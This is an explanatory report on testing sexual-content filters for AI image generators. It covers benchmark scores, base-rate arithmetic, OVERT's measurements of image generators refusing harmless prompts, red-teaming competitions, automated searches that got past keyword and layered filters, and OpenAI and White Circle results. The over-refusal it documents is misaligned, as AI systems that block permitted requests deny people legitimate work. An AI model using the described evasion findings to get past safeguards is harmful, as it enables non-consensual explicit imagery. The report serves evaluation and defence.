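Five of the seven classifiers, including the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, did worse on AI-made pictures than on real ones. The training data probably explains part of this. NSFW Detector and NudeNet were trained only on real pictures. MultiHeaded, trained only on AI-made pictures, improved by 0.123. If the AI-made pictures had simply been harder to classify, it should have done worse too. Many of the explicit AI-made pictures that the weaker classifiers missed showed nudity in an artistic rather than photographic style.

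The last three classifiers in the table are general-purpose models that process both images and text. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, had the best overall score, but its F1 across all categories ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on which of three versions of the instructions it was given. It was also slow and expensive, taking about 50 minutes and costing about $20 per 1,000 pictures. At that price, checking the 4 billion pictures that OpenAI's users now make each week would cost $80 million a week. Prices and models have changed a great deal since, but the high cost helps explain why developers kept using small classifiers.

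The safety checker performs better here than in the comparisons with human judgement described in the previous section, because *UnsafeBench* scored it only on the sexual content it was designed to detect. But its F1 score doesn't show how many explicit pictures it missed. A classifier with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.72 and misses four in ten explicit pictures. One with 60% precision and 90% recall has the same F1 but misses only one in ten, although four in ten of the pictures it flags are harmless.

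Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, found that more recent classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, still missed between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual pictures. The researchers made these pictures to look for failures, so the rates in ordinary use may well be lower. But even with a 4.1% miss rate, at least one of ten explicit pictures would get through about 34% of the time, if the misses were independent.

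### Why most blocks can be mistakes

About 40% of the pictures in *UnsafeBench* are unsafe, and every prompt in T2I-RiskyPrompt is. On a real service, the share of requests that break the rules is probably much smaller. This share, called the base rate, strongly affects what fraction of a filter's blocks are correct.

A hypothetical service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1% break the rules. Its filter catches 95% of those prompts (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (its false positive rate). These rates would look excellent in most published tests.

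| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating prompts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted prompts | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| All prompts | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

The filter blocks 2,930 prompts, of which 1,980 (67.6%) are harmless. This share is high even though the filter wrongly blocks few of the harmless prompts it checks, because harmless prompts outnumber violating ones 99 to 1.

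In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With the same recall and false positive rate but a base rate of 40%, as in *UnsafeBench*, only about 3% of the blocks would be wrong. A developer who looked only at precision on such a test set would greatly overrate the filter. To reduce the share of wrong blocks to half at a base rate of 1%, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to just under 1%.

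The filter may still be worth using. Without it, 1,000 violating prompts would reach the generator instead of 50, and a company may accept 1,980 mistaken refusals to prevent that. A user who can rephrase a mistakenly refused request loses only a few seconds, but an account ban would be much more serious, so it would be risky for a company to ban people automatically after a single block.

### Harmless requests that filters refuse

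Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, tested for false positives directly. They used a language model to write 4,600 prompts that seem risky but are harmless, in nine categories. From these they drew 200 per category for the main test and wrote harmful counterparts to them. In the sexual category, four systems gave these results:

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
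|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with the CLIP-based safety checker | 7.5% | 16.5% |

The first three systems refused nearly all the harmful prompts, but they also refused between a third and two thirds of the harmless ones. The researchers ran FLUX1.1 Pro at its strictest setting. Stable Diffusion with its old checker refused few prompts of either kind. For about 60% of the harmful prompts, it showed a picture that the researchers' judges considered harmful.

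Across all systems and groups of categories, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and excessive refusal, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match perfectly. They describe this as a fundamental trade-off. But the results for the sexual category suggest that developers have some room for improvement, because DALL-E 3 refused almost as many harmful prompts as Imagen 3 and only half as many harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's use of a language model to check prompts. The two companies may also have had different policies, in which case some of Google's refusals were deliberate.

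These refusal rates are much higher than most users would encounter, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts and kept those that another model tended to refuse. By contrast, Garcia and colleagues found that the Stable Diffusion checker flagged fewer than 1% of pictures made from everyday captions. Some of the refusals in *OVERT* may also have been correct. Stable Diffusion showed a harmful picture for 6% of the "harmless" sexual prompts. The language model that labelled the prompts also made mistakes, although people agreed with at least 92% of its "harmless" labels in every category.

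*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) took three classifiers that social media platforms might use and tested them on artistic nudes. The classifiers had trouble telling art from pornography by the picture alone, even after further training on the task. Their performance also varied with the gender of the person shown and the style of the work. The study proposed using text along with the picture, which makes sense because a title or museum caption can supply context that the picture lacks. An image generator could use the prompt in this way, but users can falsely claim an artistic purpose.

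It remains unclear how much more often filters block women's bodies than men's. In the sample from Garcia and colleagues, women accounted for a larger share of the flags than of the original pictures, but the generator may have drawn them more explicitly. The definitions used in tests can also differ for women and men. Zhang and colleagues list exposed female breasts as grounds for the label "explicit pornography", "regardless of context or artistic intent", and don't mention men's chests. Under that definition, a filter is correct to block a picture of breastfeeding or a Renaissance Venus. *Safe Latent Diffusion* counted only exposed genitals, so the same block would be a false positive.

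Medical pictures have received even less attention. *OVERT* treats sex education as permitted, but it gives no separate refusal rates for education, medicine or art. A hospital that wants to illustrate a leaflet on breast examination therefore cannot tell from these tests how often a generator would refuse. Researchers could measure this by collecting harmless requests from doctors, teachers and artists and reporting the refusal rate for each group.

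## Adversarial testing by people and programs

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people or programs look for a filter's failures and can use the result of each attempt to choose the next. A fixed set of prompts, by contrast, can reveal failures only on prompts that its makers thought to include.

A fixed test estimates how often a filter fails on a certain kind of prompt, while a search checks whether someone can find a failure with a given amount of effort. Suppose a filter misses one in 10,000 sexual prompts. A fixed test with 1,000 such prompts has about a 90% chance of finding no failure. Someone who tries 7,161 prompts, as one volunteer did in the competition described below, has roughly an even chance of finding one by blind guessing, and a better chance if they learn from their attempts.

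Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers often use red-teaming as an "existence proof". One confirmed failure shows that the filter can fail, but not how many users will see it fail. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a longer or cleverer search might have found a failure.

### A public competition to find failures

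Researchers from Harvard University, Google and other institutions organised *Adversarial Nibbler*, a public competition whose first round ran from July to October 2023. Participants looked for prompts that seemed harmless but produced unsafe pictures, including sexual, violent, hateful and stereotyped ones.

A participant typed a prompt into a website, which returned up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The site showed the pictures in random order and did not name the models. The participant could submit a harmful picture with its prompt, or change the prompt and try again. Five professional raters then judged each submission. The participant earned 0.2 points for each rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. Participants could also earn a bonus for variety.

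214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 submitted something. Website statistics suggest that more than half of them were in North America and almost none in Africa. They tried about 12,000 different prompts and made 1,518 submissions, which contained about 1,240 different prompts. Roughly one prompt in ten led to a submission. This is not a failure rate, because participants chose what to try and did not have to submit everything they found.

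One participant contributed more than a third of the submissions. The organisers gave this person's submissions less weight in some analyses, but the totals suggest that they included every submission when they tested classifiers. The classifier results may partly reflect one person's habits.

### What the classifiers caught

The organisers checked how many of the failures automatic classifiers would have caught. They mainly used closed-source classifiers that they could not share, five for prompts and seven for pictures, each trained to detect a particular kind of harm. They counted a prompt as flagged if any text classifier gave it a high score, and applied the same rule to the pictures. This check was separate from any filters the generators already had.

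At least two raters labelled the picture sexually explicit in 805 of the submissions. The text classifiers flagged 21.4% of these, and the image classifiers flagged 99.5%.

The text figure counts only the prompts that people had rated unsafe, about 421 of the 805 that led to sexual pictures. The classifiers flagged about 90 of these. At least three of the five raters considered the wording of each of the other 384 or so prompts safe. The classifiers flagged about 32 of those, which counted as false positives. Altogether, the classifiers would have stopped about 15% of the 805 prompts. A prompt filter that always agreed with the raters would still have let nearly half of the 805 through.

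The image figure is less impressive than it looks, because the raters considered only about 10 of the 805 pictures safe, and the image classifiers flagged about 8 of those. So few safe pictures cannot show how the classifiers would treat swimwear or a painted nude.

The full set of submissions, covering all kinds of harm, has more safe items. The organisers also ran three publicly available classifiers on it. These percentages follow from the shares they published:

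| Classifier | What it checks | Unsafe items flagged | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source text classifiers | Prompt | 31% | 16% |
| Perspective API, made for online comments | Prompt | Under 1% | 0% |
| Classifier trained on Reddit posts | Prompt | 61% | 48% |
| Closed-source image classifiers | Picture | 86% | 13% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Picture | 40% | 4% |

The Reddit classifier caught more unsafe prompts than the other two text systems, but it also flagged almost half of the safe ones. None of the three separated safe prompts from unsafe ones well.

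The Stable Diffusion checker's 40% includes violence and stereotypes, which its developers never designed it to detect. But it correctly flagged only about 430 pictures of any kind, and about 795 of the sexually explicit pictures were unsafe. Even if all 430 were sexual, it still missed about 46% of those 795. The test may have been harsh, since some of the generators had their own filters, which could have removed the pictures that were easiest to recognise.

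### Why the ranking reversed

Text filters did better than image checkers on the fixed prompts of T2I-RiskyPrompt but worse in the competition, mainly because of its scoring. Participants earned the most points for text that people considered harmless and pictures that people considered clearly unsafe, which made the task very hard for a text classifier and fairly easy for an image classifier. T2I-RiskyPrompt did the reverse, using a language model to make each prompt's forbidden content more explicit.

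The image classifiers had another advantage, which was that participants never saw their decisions and so could not look for pictures that the classifiers missed. When Xie and colleagues searched for such pictures, they found miss rates of up to 36%. Either kind of filter can look weak if testers concentrate on it.

For about half of the submissions, participants said they had used no particular tactic and did not know why the generator had failed. Ordinary users could presumably come across some of the same failures by accident.

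The competition continued after 2023. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, count 6,105 prompts from four rounds. But their own tests used DALL-E 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current commercial products.

### Searches by programs

A program can try far more prompts than a person. Zhang and colleagues tested five automated search methods against the same filters they had compared on fixed prompts. They took 50 prompts from each category of T2I-RiskyPrompt, rewrote them with each method, and generated the images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the risk ratios for explicit pornography.

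| Filter | Original prompts | Least successful method | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0% | 2% | 90% |
| Text classifier | 4% | 4% | 56% |
| CLIP image classifier | 14% | 16% | 58% |
| Q16 image classifier | 72% | 72% | 86% |
| All four combined | 0% | 0% | 48% |

The keyword list blocked all the original prompts, but one method got past it for 90% of them. The same method succeeded for only 10% when the embedding-based text classifier was in place. A keyword list checks spelling and an embedding classifier checks meaning, so one may catch a prompt that the other misses.

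Combining the filters helped a great deal against four of the five methods, which succeeded for at most 8% of the prompts. The fifth still succeeded for 24 of the 50 prompts, or 48%. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 35% to 61%.

This fifth method had succeeded for 54% of the prompts against the keyword list alone, so the other three filters added little protection against it. If the four filters had failed independently, its success rate against all of them would have been about 14%, the product of its rates against each one. Correcting for prompts that the generator never turned into an explicit picture raises this to 26% at most. The actual rate was nearly twice that, which suggests that the filters tended to miss the same prompts. A developer who assumes that the filters fail independently could greatly overestimate how much protection they provide together.

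### Why a filter and a generator can disagree

A prompt filter has to predict what the generator will draw, but the two are usually separate models trained on different data. A text classifier typically learns from prompts or posts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, while an image generator learns from captioned pictures which visual features tend to accompany which words. The filter may therefore give a low risk score to a prompt that leads the generator to draw something sexual.

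If E is the set of prompts that lead to explicit pictures and A is the set that the filter allows, the failures are the prompts in both sets:

failures = E ∩ A

With a second filter, a prompt has to be in both filters' allowed sets to get through:

failures = E ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂

Adding a filter can only reduce the number of prompts that get through and produce explicit pictures. Some will still get through unless every such prompt is blocked by at least one filter. Adding a filter can only increase false positives, because the combination blocks everything that either filter blocks. If two filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless prompts, together they block between 2% and 4%.

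Users can cause the mismatch without bad intentions. In the competition, raters saw nothing wrong with the wording of about 384 prompts that produced sexual pictures. Because generation starts from random noise, a prompt may give an explicit picture in only one run out of ten. A prompt filter must then either block a request that usually gives a harmless result or sometimes let an explicit picture through.

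### How to read a success rate

Researchers usually summarise an adversarial test with an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this is generally the share of goals that the testers reached, often after many attempts at each, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. They argue that two rates are comparable only if both accurately measure the same kind of probability.

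The competition and the automated test differ in almost every relevant respect:

| | *Adversarial Nibbler* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers | 214 people | Five automated methods |
| Starting point | Participants' own ideas | 50 benchmark prompts per category |
| Access | Pictures from unnamed models | A picture or a refusal |
| Attempts | 1 to 7,161 prompts per person | Varies by method |
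| Pictures per prompt | Up to 12, from several models | Two, from one model |
| Judge | Five trained raters | A small model that processes text and images |
| Main result | Share of known failures that classifiers flag | Share of prompts that get past a filter |

A searcher's access to the generator and its filters affects how much they can learn from each attempt. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the searcher knew nothing about either. Someone with a local copy of the filter could test it as often as they liked without anyone noticing, while a hosted service can limit requests or suspend accounts. A success rate from an unmonitored laboratory test may therefore overstate what a customer of such a service could achieve.

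The number of attempts can matter more than the search method. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study of language models that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older method got only one. In their own experiment, they submitted each unaltered request 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised methods on the same model, though with a different judge. In image tests, generating more pictures per prompt also raises the success rate.

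The choice of starting prompts also affects the success rate. The earlier study's "harmful" requests included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering it probably breaks no rule, but the study counted an answer as a successful attack.

Finally, somebody or something has to decide which results count as failures. If p is the true success rate, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate, the expected reported rate is

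r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a filter fails for 1% of prompts, and the judge has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The reported failure rate would be about 5.9%, and more than four in five of the reported failures would be the judge's mistakes. Comparing two systems with the same judge can still be misleading if its errors differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%.

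Automatic judges of sexual pictures differ widely in what they flag. Zhang and colleagues tried their judging method with six general-purpose models, which recognised between 60% and 96% of the explicit pictures. Quaye and colleagues used three automatic judges to compare pictures from the competition with pictures from a larger set of prompts, which language models had derived from the originals. Two of the judges ranked the sets in opposite orders. NudeNet flagged 41% of the pictures from the original prompts as unsafe and 31% of those from the new prompts, while the Stable Diffusion checker flagged 15% and 36%.

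People disagree too, though less about sexual content than about some other harms. In the 2023 announcement of *Adversarial Nibbler*, the organisers declined to set a single criterion for "safe" or "unsafe". Participants labelled 821 pictures sexually explicit, and a majority of raters applied that label to 769. For stereotypes, the numbers were 407 and 3. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a later dataset drawn from the competition. For 36% of its items, the participant had chosen "unsafe" and every trained rater had chosen "safe". That dataset contains more disputed items than the original collection, so the 36% overstates how often this happened in the competition.

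Success rates from different papers therefore can't be used to rank filters or generators reliably, even when the measures share a name. A developer choosing between two filters would need to run the same searches against both, with the same starting prompts and limits on attempts and pictures. People would then need to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each filter.

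## Tests of commercial image generators

Outside testers usually can't tell which of a commercial generator's filters blocked a request, but the company that runs it can measure each filter separately. OpenAI published such measurements in 2026. Its filters stopped nearly all the sexual pictures in its tests, and its September model let slightly fewer through than its April model. That autumn, the security company White Circle tested some of the same models and found the newer ones easier to defeat.

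### How OpenAI's safety stack handles a request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks at three points. One check happens before a request reaches the image generator. For example, if a user uploads a photograph of a friend and asks ChatGPT to change her clothes, safety classifiers check whether the request breaks OpenAI's policy. ChatGPT refuses the request if they flag it.

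If the request passes, a second system checks all inputs to the image generator, including the photograph. OpenAI calls this system a safety reasoning model. It can process both text and images, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the company's content policies. If it finds a violation, the generator does not run. Otherwise, the generator makes the picture, and the same model checks it before the user sees it.

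OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report how often these checks block permitted requests. OpenAI (2025) did track mistaken refusals in its card for the GPT-4o image generator.

### What each layer caught in Images 2.0

For its main test, OpenAI designed 3,112 prompts to produce pictures that break its rules on sex, violence and other subjects. It generated a picture from each prompt, apparently even where the filters would normally have blocked it. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and by the consensus of those judgments, 685 pictures broke the rules.

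OpenAI then checked how many of the 685 each layer would have stopped. The prompt layer evaluates the request, and the image layer evaluates the picture. The company repeated the test in "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it generates an image. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures and does not appear in the card.

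| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Expected misses if the layers failed independently | About 20 | About 56 |

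In standard mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of the violating pictures and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If a miss by one layer made a miss by the other no more likely, the number that got past both would be

685 × 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 20

The actual number was 27, so the errors overlapped somewhat more than independent errors would. The prompt layer caught 78% of the pictures that the image layer caught and 69% of those it missed. The evidence for the extra overlap is borderline, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. In thinking mode, the expected and actual numbers almost match.

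OpenAI's result looks much better than that of Zhang and colleagues, whose most successful search got past four combined filters nearly twice as often as it would have if the filters' errors were independent. But that search could keep looking for prompts that all four filters missed, while OpenAI's prompts were fixed in advance. Two layers that fail almost independently on a fixed set of prompts can still share weaknesses that a search would find.

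The results for thinking mode also show why recall can mislead when the generator changes. Combined recall fell from 96.1% to 87.5%, which looks like a step backwards. Yet the share of all pictures that broke the rules and got past both layers hardly changed, at 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn a prohibited request into a safe one, so the model produced far fewer violating pictures in the first place. It probably defused the most obvious requests, which left the filters with a smaller and harder set of pictures to catch. (The 6,944 pictures also carry less information than the number suggests, because OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once to collect enough violations.)

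OpenAI reports that 99.1% of the prompts led to a safe result in standard mode, mostly because 78% of the pictures were acceptable before any filter checked them. The filters blocked 96.1% of the unacceptable pictures, which is a better measure of how well they work.

Even that figure depends on the grader, because OpenAI calculated recall only over the pictures that its grader labeled as violating. If the grader and the filters miss the same pictures, those pictures are left out of the calculation. For example, if the grader and both layers had all missed another 35 violating pictures, true recall would be 658 out of 720, or 91.4%, and the filters would have missed 62 pictures instead of 27. The card does not report any human check of the grader's decisions.

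### Sexual content in Images 2.5

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026, gives separate results for sexual pictures, which the April card does not. It compares two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on the same prompts. OpenAI published only percentages for each category, but those for sexual content fit a test with 193 prompts, and the counts in this table are based on that number.

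| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 20 (10.4%) | 169 (87.6%) | 4 (2.07%) |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 20 (10.4%) | 172 (89.1%) | 1 (0.52%) |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 28 (14.5%) | 163 (84.5%) | 2 (1.04%) |

The fall from 2.07% to 0.52% is a difference of only three pictures. OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference in violating pictures shown, in this category or any other.

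The test it used, McNemar's test, considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. If the models are equally good, each is as likely as the other to have failed on any of those prompts, as in a coin toss. In the most favourable case for Sunburst, it avoided three of the old model's four failures and added none. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25), so the p-value is 0.25, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

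No result on these prompts could have shown a statistically significant improvement, because Images 2.0 failed on only four of them. Even a perfect successor would have produced a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, and significance would have required fixing at least six failures without adding any. OpenAI would have to use several times as many sexual prompts, or harder ones, to find out whether its filters are getting better at blocking sexual images.

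The card gives more information about how much depends on the filters. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 77.0% of prompts across all categories but for only 10.4% of sexual prompts, and the filters had to block nearly all the rest. The sexual prompts may have been more direct. Either way, a weakness in the filters would matter more for sexual prompts than for a category such as hate, where 87.7% of prompts led to a safe picture.

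Results from different cards are hard to compare, even for the same model. In the April card, 0.87% of the pictures from Images 2.0 in standard mode broke the rules and got past the filters. In the September card, the overall figure for Images 2.0 is 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but it may have revised the prompts, the grader or the filters.

The same problem affects Images 2.6, which OpenAI released on 4 November 2026. The company lists the model's card in *Deployment safety*, its index of safety documents. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI tested the new model on 3,077 difficult prompts. Violating images got past the filters for 1.72% of the prompts with the new Sunburst and 2.14% with the new Flare. In September, the overall figures for the earlier versions were 1.09% and 1.41%. But when OpenAI compared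 the new versions with the old ones, it found no statistically significant overall difference, so the November prompts were probably harder.

Images 2.6 can also make short animations. According to OpenAI, Arab 48 reports, a violation can come from the movement or order of the frames even when every frame is acceptable by itself. A checker that examines one frame at a time would miss such a violation. OpenAI added controls for animations, some stricter than those for still pictures, but acknowledged that these violations remain difficult to detect.

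### White Circle's test from outside

White Circle, an AI security company, published a preprint in September 2026 on whether commercial generators would produce nudity that their rules prohibit. An automated search got past the safeguards of models from OpenAI and Google in some of its attempts. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that both companies released new models after these tests, and that White Circle then tested those as well.

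EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |

The rate more than doubled for both companies. GPT-Image-2 is the model behind Images 2.0, so OpenAI's row covers two of the models in the company's September card. White Circle also tested DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model from 2023, and succeeded in 13.3% of attempts. Some news reports generalized this result. Infobae, for instance, gave 13% as the success rate for OpenAI's generators as a group, although the rate for GPT-Image-2 was a quarter of that.

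White Circle generated three pictures per attempt and counted an attempt as successful if at least one picture violated the nudity rules. A success rate of 7.8% therefore means that between 2.6% and 7.8% of the pictures broke the rules, depending on how many did so in each successful attempt. For GPT-Image-2, the older model, the range is 1.1% to 3.3%. OpenAI's own figure for sexual prompts with Images 2.0 was 2.07%, which falls inside that range, so the two tests roughly agree about that model.

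OpenAI's figure of 1.04% for Flare is well below White Circle's minimum of 2.6%. But that figure comes from two pictures from 193 prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.7%. OpenAI's internal test is too small to rule out White Circle's result.

EURweb does not give the number of attempts behind each percentage in White Circle's comparison. The difference between OpenAI's two models could easily be chance with 100 attempts per model, but almost certainly not with 1,000. Part of the increase could also come from the search rather than the models if the search had more tries against the newer models or had already learned from the older ones.

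White Circle suggested two reasons for the increase, according to Watson. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. The company has not shown that either is correct. The first could explain the increase even if the filters had not changed, because a generator that understands more requests can turn more of the prompts that get past a filter into explicit pictures.

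In an outside test with a fixed set of prompts, *A Safety Report* found that Nano Banana Pro, a related Google model, gave a safe result 52% of the time, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Those averages are weak evidence about nudity because they cover every kind of unsafe content, and both models had the most trouble with violence and disturbing pictures. Nano Banana Pro tended to change a risky prompt into a safer one, much as OpenAI's thinking mode does. Seedream usually either blocked a request or let it through, and what it let through was often very harmful.

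### How a fixed test and a search can disagree

A filter can get better at blocking the prompts in a fixed test while getting worse at blocking the prompts that a search finds. In this invented example, 95% of the prompts in the fixed test describe sexual content in familiar ways and the rest in unusual ways. The search has learned to concentrate on unusual prompts, which make up 80% of those it finds.

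| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on familiar prompts | 2% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate on unusual prompts | 4% | 10% |
| Result of the fixed test | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Result of the search | 3.6% | 8.1% |

The developer and the outside tester would both be correct in reporting that the failure rate had halved on the developer's test and more than doubled on the tester's own test. Which result matters more depends on who uses the generator. The new model is safer for people who type ordinary requests, but it makes explicit pictures easier to get for a person determined to get them.

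Developers can also produce this pattern by fixing the failures they know about. OpenAI says it trained its safety models further in response to feedback it collected. There is no sign in its cards that it trained them on the test prompts, but the feedback and the test may well contain similar kinds of failure. Test scores would then improve faster than the filters do in general. A developer could check for this by adding prompts that nobody had used before the new model was finished.

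Fixed tests are still better than searches for comparing two versions of a generator. Both versions get the same prompts, so the developer can see which failures are new and rerun those prompts after a repair. A search adapts to each model, so two searches rarely try the same prompts.

The two tests may also apply different rules. OpenAI graded its pictures against its own policy on sexual content, and White Circle judged nudity with criteria calibrated against human reviewers. The companies may have tested different safeguards too. White Circle sent its requests through a public interface for developers, according to Infobae, and a company can have different checks there than in its consumer app.

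White Circle, a security company, benefits commercially when customers believe that built-in safeguards are weak. It has also called for mandatory testing by independent organisations, which would create work for companies like it. Its founder, Denis Shilov, objects that AI laboratories evaluate their own safety and set their own standards. OpenAI also has an interest in publishing low failure rates. These interests do not show that either company's figures are wrong, but they could affect which tests each company runs and which results it publishes. OpenAI did not respond when the news site Ars Technica asked about the weaknesses White Circle had found.

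A third party could settle much of the disagreement by testing both generations of models with the same fixed set of prompts, search, limits and human graders. Dmitrii Kharlapenko, an engineer at White Circle, pointed out that there is no agreed minimum standard for such tests.

### Abuse that needs no filter failure

Both kinds of test count only pictures that a filter should have stopped, so they leave out harmful pictures that the rules allow. JCNET's *Além de Grok, ChatGPT também tira roupa de pessoas sem permissão* (2026) describes how reporters asked ChatGPT in January 2026 to replace the clothes of people in photographs with swimwear, and it did. They used pictures of the reporter and of AI-generated people to avoid exposing anyone else.

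OpenAI told the reporters that it had recently changed its system because the old one was too restrictive, blocking pictures of breastfeeding, for example, and of adults in swimwear in nonsexual contexts. The company also said that it had protections against the use of people's images without consent, but did not comment on the reporters' examples. The filters may therefore have worked as OpenAI intended. Loosening the rule removed a source of false positives but also made it easier to generate images that partially undress someone without their consent.

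Such a picture can cause legal as well as personal harm. Clarice Tavares, research director at the Brazilian organisation InternetLab, told the reporters that courts there can treat pictures of people in swimwear as intimate images. In 2020 one of the country's highest courts found a man guilty of sharing photographs of his former girlfriend in swimwear.

JCNET cites an estimate by the independent researcher Genevieve Oh that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made 6,700 sexually suggestive or nude pictures an hour on 5 and 6 January. She could make this estimate because Grok posts its pictures publicly on the social network X. A similar estimate for ChatGPT would be much harder for outsiders because it doesn't post its pictures publicly. After authorities threatened penalties, xAI said it had introduced measures against edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

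Other image tools have no working filter. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* reports that seven complied with a direct request to undress a woman in a picture. The researchers used the same request each time and did not try to get around any safeguard. Nine models are too few to represent everything on the platform.

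To learn what people ask such tools to do, AI Forensics also set up image-editing pages on Hugging Face that recorded requests but could not make pictures. The pages received more than 1,000 requests in seven days, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress a person, which is about 61% of all requests. Women were the targets in 95% of these attempts, and nearly 7% involved children. The figures describe only people who tried an unfamiliar editing page that week, who are not typical of everyone who uses image generators.

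Where the base rate is 61%, fewer than 2% of the hypothetical filter's blocks would be wrong, compared with about two thirds at a base rate of 1%. This supports AI Forensics' recommendation that Hugging Face check both the prompts and the finished pictures on the pages where visitors run models. Hugging Face's policies already prohibit sexual pictures of people who have not consented, but Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, said that the platform leaves safeguards to individual developers and that many have added none.

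Checks on those pages would not stop people who run a model at home, but they could deter people who are merely curious. According to Infobae, a study Google released in July 2026 surveyed internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. Of those who admitted making nude pictures with AI, 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting with the technology. Some of them would presumably have given up if the first tool they tried had refused.

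## Experiments with filtered training data

Besides checking prompts and finished pictures, developers can remove sexual pictures from the training data. A model that never saw such pictures should produce fewer of them, leaving less for the later filters to catch. Two research teams have tested this by training models on filtered and unfiltered data. In both studies, filtering reduced the models' ability to produce sexual pictures but did not eliminate it.

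### How developers filter training data

OpenAI gave another reason to filter early when it described how it trained DALL-E 2, its 2022 generator. A developer can teach a model something new later, but making the model forget something is much harder. OpenAI therefore preferred to remove too much data rather than too little.

OpenAI first defined the sexual and violent pictures it wanted to exclude. It trained classifiers on a few hundred examples per category, and people then labelled more pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. The improved classifiers scored every picture in a collection of several hundred million, and OpenAI removed those that scored above a threshold, which it set low to catch as many of the unwanted pictures as possible. This removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures did not fit OpenAI's definitions.

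OpenAI then trained two copies of an earlier model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit pictures, but it also drew fewer women. When OpenAI asked it for a CEO, it drew almost exclusively men. The filters had reduced the number of captions containing "woman" by 14% and the number containing "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that web pictures show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

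To correct this, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filters had made rarer. It trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and set each picture's weight to

w = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts as if it appeared four times. With these weights, the frequencies of the words "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes looser general filters for the next model, with narrower ones for the most graphic material. This change let OpenAI keep more data and reduced the bias against pictures of women.

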